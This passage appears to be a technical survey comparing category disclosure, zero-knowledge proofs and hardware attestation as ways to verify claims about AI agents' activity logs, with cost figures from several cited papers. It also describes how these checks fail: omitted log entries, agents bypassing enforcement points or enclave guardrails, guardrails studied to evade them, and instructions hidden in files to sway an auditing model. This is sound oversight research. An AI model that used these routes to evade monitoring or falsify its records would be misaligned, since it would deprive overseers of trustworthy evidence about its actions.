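Condrey says current implementations of Groth16, a widely used proof system, support up to about 10⁸ constraints. Condrey's prover took about 2.5 microseconds per constraint, the one in *CATP* about 4, and the one in Zhou's *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) about 10. If those rates held beyond that limit, the proof would take roughly half an hour to two hours. Memory is a bigger obstacle, since Condrey's figures imply about 4 KB per constraint, or 3 TB in total.

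**Circuit-friendly hashes.** Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge circuits, needs about 250 constraints per hash. The tree has about 20,000 leaves and nodes, so the total falls to 5 × 10⁶ constraints. By the same estimates, the proof would take 13 to 50 seconds and about 20 GB of memory. The payload commitments can stay in SHA-256 because the circuit never opens them. But the issuer has to build the tree with Poseidon from the start, and cryptographers have studied Poseidon for far less time than SHA-256.

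**Recursion.** A recursive proof includes a check of an earlier proof. The issuer could prove the first ten entries, then prove the next ten along with the statement "the previous proof was valid and its count was 0", and so on. Each step would need about 750,000 constraints for SHA-256, plus those for checking the previous proof. This solves the memory problem and lets the issuer generate proofs while the agent runs, but it does not reduce the total hashing. Folding, a newer technique, reduces the computation in each step by postponing most of the checking to the end. Condrey lists it as future work.

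Groth16 also needs a setup ceremony for each circuit, in which several parties each contribute a secret and then destroy it. If they all kept their secrets and colluded, they could forge proofs. The limit of two blocked actions can be an input to the circuit, so it can be changed to three without a new ceremony. Changing the layout of the leaves requires a new one. PLONK, another proof system, reuses one setup for many circuits. According to Condrey, a PLONK proof is about 500 bytes and takes about 25 ms to verify, compared with 256 bytes and 8 ms for Groth16. Bulletproofs needs no setup at all.

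### What the published measurements cover

None of the following measurements is for a claim about a whole agent log:

| System | What it proves | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condrey | Features of a one-hour typing session fall within human ranges | 23.4 s | 8.2 ms per proof |
| *CATP*, optional Groth16 backend | An action meets a simplified authorisation rule | 503 ms (median) | 0.86 ms |
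| Zhou, basic version | An agent's certificate is genuine, with every field visible | No proof needed | 97 µs |
| Zhou, private version | A 16-field certificate is genuine, with six fields visible | 14.7 ms | 13.8 ms |
| Gopalakrishna | One hidden 32-bit amount is within a limit | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms |

Ranking these systems by speed would be meaningless because they do different jobs. Even timings from the same paper may not be comparable. *CATP* reports 174 ms for verifying a signed receipt, which includes running a complete command-line program that also checks an export of the log. Its 0.86 ms for verifying a zero-knowledge proof covers only one step in checking a much narrower rule, so the 200-fold difference doesn't show that signatures are slower to verify. The 503 ms it reports for proving includes compiling the circuit, and the proving step alone averaged 50.8 ms over five runs.

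Condrey's figures are for process attestation, which uses evidence about how someone typed a text to show that a person composed it. The paper reports a 256-byte proof for a one-hour session. However, its deployment estimate is based on one such proof for each of the session's 120 checkpoints, for a total of about 30 KB and one second of verification.

Zhou's two versions can be compared fairly because both check an agent's certificate. Hiding ten of the sixteen fields makes verification about 142 times slower, but it still takes only 13.8 ms, which is negligible for most purposes. The paper's closest measurement to recomputing a log is an audit of 100,000 signed records, which took 3.46 seconds.

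### A valid proof over a false log

A proof for claim B covers only the numbers the issuer committed to. If the issuer leaves a third blocked action out of the log, or commits to 0 for it, the committed bits still add up to two. The proof is valid, but the verifier gets the wrong count of blocked actions in the run.

In Gopalakrishna's case study, an agent proves that a client's order is within a $10 million limit without revealing the amount, which is $7.35 million. If the order were really for $12.5 million and the agent committed to $7.35 million, the proof would still pass. The proof shows that the committed amount is within the limit, but not that it matches the amount in the order system. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap.

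The preferred solution is to run the prover next to the system that holds the original data and have that system sign the commitment. An agent log has no such system unless someone else also recorded the actions. The paper also requires the gateway to refuse any governed action that arrives without a proof, because an agent that can reach the service by another route does not need to prove anything.

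A predicate can also be too weak. Condrey tested simulated forgers who knew the acceptable range for each typing feature and kept their fake data within it. The original circuit accepted their sessions almost every time, even though the cryptography worked correctly. Checking how the features vary together would add only about 3,500 constraints and, by the paper's estimate, reduce the chance of accepting a whole forged session to below one in 10¹².

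### When the claim depends on an outside source

Suppose an issuer wants to prove that every hidden address in its log is in the EU, according to an outside lookup service. If the service publishes its whole database, the issuer can include the database in the circuit. If the service only allows lookups of individual addresses, the proof also has to cover the results of those lookups.

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove that zero-knowledge proofs are impossible in general for computations that query an outside source. They model the source as an oracle, a function that anyone can query but nobody can look inside. They show that some computations using a random oracle have no zero-knowledge proof, even if the verifier may take much longer than the computation itself. They also rule out a weaker form of privacy, in which the verifier may learn part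 of the secret but not enough to reconstruct a valid secret.

The proof uses an enormous table with one row for each possible secret. Each row contains random bits that the oracle reveals one at a time, and a secret is valid if its row is all zeros. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A cheating prover picks any row, pretends it is all zeros, and runs the honest prover's program on the pretended answers.
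2. The verifier receives exactly the messages an honest prover would have sent if the row really were all zeros.
3. The verifier must accept if the row is all zeros and reject if the table has no such row. The messages are the same in both cases, so it has to query that row itself.
4. To query the row, the verifier has to name it, and the name is the secret.

In the lookup example, the verifier would have to ask the service about the hidden addresses. The theorem does not affect the proof for claim B, which depends only on the committed log. It also does not rule out private proofs for all claims involving an outside source, because its own proof uses a deliberately difficult computation and real services are not random.

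Signatures remove the obstacle because the verifier no longer has to query the oracle. If the oracle signs each question together with its answer, the prover can collect the signed answers beforehand and prove that they are genuine without revealing the questions. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this works, with fast verification, for every computation that uses an oracle, assuming only that collision-resistant hash functions exist. The signer sees the questions, and everyone has to trust it to sign only true answers and protect its key.

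An outside proxy could support a much stronger version of claim A by signing its list of connections for run 0417. The issuer could then prove that every allowed connection on the list went to the model provider, without revealing the addresses. The claim would rest on the proxy's record instead of the issuer's. The proxy would have to sign the list as a whole, because if it signed each connection separately, the issuer could leave out one that contradicted the claim.

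### The case for signatures and the case for recursive proofs

Basu (2026) argues in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that signed receipts offer a better trade-off than zero-knowledge proofs for interactive agents. The software that runs the agent's tools creates a receipt for each call, and a checker compares the model's statements with the receipts. The method added less than 15 ms per response. On 1,800 test scenarios, two-thirds of them with planted errors, the checker detected 94.2% of invented tool references, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing.

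The paper objects that zero-knowledge proofs take minutes, need specialised hardware, and show only that a computation was correct, not that its output is true. The first two objections apply to proofs that a language model ran correctly. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters. That inference is a far larger computation than counting blocked actions, so the first two objections are weak against a proof of claim B.

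The third objection is right, but a signed log can be false too. Basu's receipts are useful because the model cannot write them, but an operator that controls the software could forge them. They also use HMAC with a shared key, so anyone who can check a receipt could also forge one. An issuer would need public-key signatures to convince outsiders.

Simplicity is the better argument for signatures. If the category labels can be public, a signed root and a list of rows give the verifier the same assurance about the log as a zero-knowledge proof would. A customer could count the blocked actions in run 0417 by reading the rows.

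The case for recursive proofs is strongest when the data are sensitive and several agents share the work. *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI*, from o1Labs, a company building such technology, gives the example of a fund whose investor wants to know that its trading agent obeyed the investor's limits on every trade. The fund can't show its positions because they would reveal its strategy, and category labels don't help because the limits concern amounts and names in the payloads. If the agent delegates work to others, a recursive proof can combine all their proofs into one, whereas category disclosure would produce a separate list for each log.

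o1Labs recommends this approach only when someone distrusts the operator, the inputs are sensitive and agents delegate work. If the operator can reveal everything, it says, "plaintext and a signature will do". The article gives no measurements, and it goes too far in saying that a verifier need not trust the operator, who could still let actions bypass the enforcement point.

### How hardware attestation works

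Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area that the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or alter. Hardware attestation is a signed report from the processor about what ran in the enclave. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes hardware attestation as a "hardware-backed zero-knowledge proof" because a verifier can learn the result of a check without seeing the data.

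The paper's own system runs security checks on secret source code, but the method could also be applied to an activity log:

1. The issuer loads a published checking program into the enclave. The processor records a hash of the program, called a measurement.
2. The program reads the full log, rebuilds the root and evaluates claims A and B. It then puts a hash of the root, run identifier, predicates and results into the report.
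3. The processor signs the report with a key tied to the hardware.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, computes the measurement from the published program, and compares both hashes.

The program can also read the payloads and apply the classification rules to every entry. This catches any label that contradicts its payload, though not a payload that is itself false, and it requires neither random sampling nor showing anyone the payloads. Ordinary software can do this with modest overhead, whereas a zero-knowledge proof requires more computation as the check becomes more complex.

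With trusted hardware, the verifier has to trust the manufacturer, the processor's isolation and the checking program. Imamura cites an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted signing keys from current processors by tapping the memory connection with equipment costing less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key can forge reports. Imamura therefore recommends running the enclave on machines owned by a neutral party, such as a cloud provider, so that nobody with a reason to cheat has physical access.

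When the hardware manufacturer fixes a flaw and withdraws trust in the old version, existing reports no longer pass verification and the issuer has to run the check again. The issuer must therefore keep the activity log's payloads for as long as the report is needed.

An issuer could also check several versions of its log and present only the favourable result. Imamura raises the same problem for code audits and advises verifiers to specify the audits they require. For a log, the issuer should give the verifier the signed root before running the check.

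### Putting the recorder inside the hardware

A checking program can check only the log it receives, so hardware attestation, like a zero-knowledge proof, can't show that the log accurately records what the agent did. To close this gap, the hardware has to protect the recording of the log as well as the check.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, come close to this. They put an agent into an enclave on Amazon's cloud, along with a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's messages. A published wrapper program routes all of the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail. The developer's agent stays secret, and users receive a report showing that the guardrail ran on a particular response.

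The enclave made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower. Creating a report took 98 ms and verifying it took 5.1 ms. The enclave also needed a larger machine, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104. In simulated attacks, verification detected every change to the guardrail's code, the report or the response.

If the wrapper also wrote the activity log and controlled the only route to the network, the operator could not secretly omit a connection from the log. This design would provide the strongest evidence for claim A of any discussed here, but it depends on the wrapper having no flaws. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent able to run arbitrary commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail, and suggest letting the developer contribute only text prompts. A coding agent has to run commands, so the recorder would need to be isolated from it within the enclave. The verifier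 must also trust Amazon and any outside model provider.

The warning in the title is that an agent can run a safety check and still be unsafe. One of the guardrails tested caught only 54% of unsafe content, and a developer can study the published guardrail to find ways around it. A report that a policy check ran on every action has the same weakness.

Trusted hardware can also support claims that no circuit can express. In Rowstron's *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a language model inside an enclave inspects private data and answers a verifier's questions with true, false, unsure or error. Rowstron tested it on the code behind 21 research papers, with questions such as whether the code implements the system the paper describes. A similar auditor could judge whether an agent revealed a customer's identity.

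Each answer reveals at most two bits, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits. But the model can be wrong, and the data's owner can hide instructions in the files to influence it. The design keeps signed evidence of every file the auditor read, which could expose this later but does not prevent it. If the auditor uses a commercial model outside the enclave, that model's provider also sees some of the data.

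### Which method suits which case

| | Category disclosure | Zero-knowledge proof | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier sees | Every entry's category and outcome, and the number of entries | The result; the construction for claim B also shows the number of entries | The result and the published checking program |
| What the verifier trusts | The issuer's log and labels | The issuer's committed data, the cryptography and, for Groth16, the setup | The manufacturer, the host's physical security and the program; also the issuer's log, unless the recorder is inside |
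| Cost for 10,000 entries | 340 KB; 20 to 30 ms to verify | Seconds with Pedersen commitments; up to hours with SHA-256 in a circuit (estimates) | Close to an ordinary check, plus about 0.1 s for a report; more if the agent runs inside |
| Supported predicates | Counts and patterns of public labels | Precise rules about hidden labels or payloads | Anything a program can check, including a model's judgement |
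| Main failure | A false label or missing entry passes | False data pass; a broken setup allows forged proofs | A stolen hardware key or a flawed program allows false reports |

Category disclosure is the best choice when the claim concerns only categories and outcomes and the issuer can safely reveal them. These conditions hold for claims A and B in most runs, especially when the labels are coarse. Category disclosure is also the easiest to use in a dispute, because a wrong result is visible in the rows, whereas a forged proof or hardware report looks just like a genuine one.

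A zero-knowledge proof is worth the extra work when even coarse labels reveal too much, or when the claim is that hidden values satisfy a precise rule, such as a trading limit. The issuer should choose log commitments suited to these proofs before the run, since proving the same claim over an ordinary SHA-256 tree could take hundreds of times more computation.

Hardware attestation suits checks that are too complex for a zero-knowledge circuit, such as applying long classification rules to every payload. It also suits customers who mainly fear a falsified log, provided the recorder runs inside the enclave and a neutral party owns the machine.

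The methods can be combined. Gopalakrishna links a hardware attestation to a zero-knowledge proof by including a hash of the commitment in the attestation report and a hash of the report in the proof, so nobody can replace either one. The verifier learns that the predicate holds and which program read the value. So far the design has run only with a simulated hardware signer. The enclave needs an encrypted connection to the original data source, or the host could feed the program false data.

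For an issuer with a limited budget, adding an outside proxy that records every connection will usually strengthen claim A more than replacing category disclosure with a zero-knowledge proof, because only the proxy could reveal an upload missing from the log.
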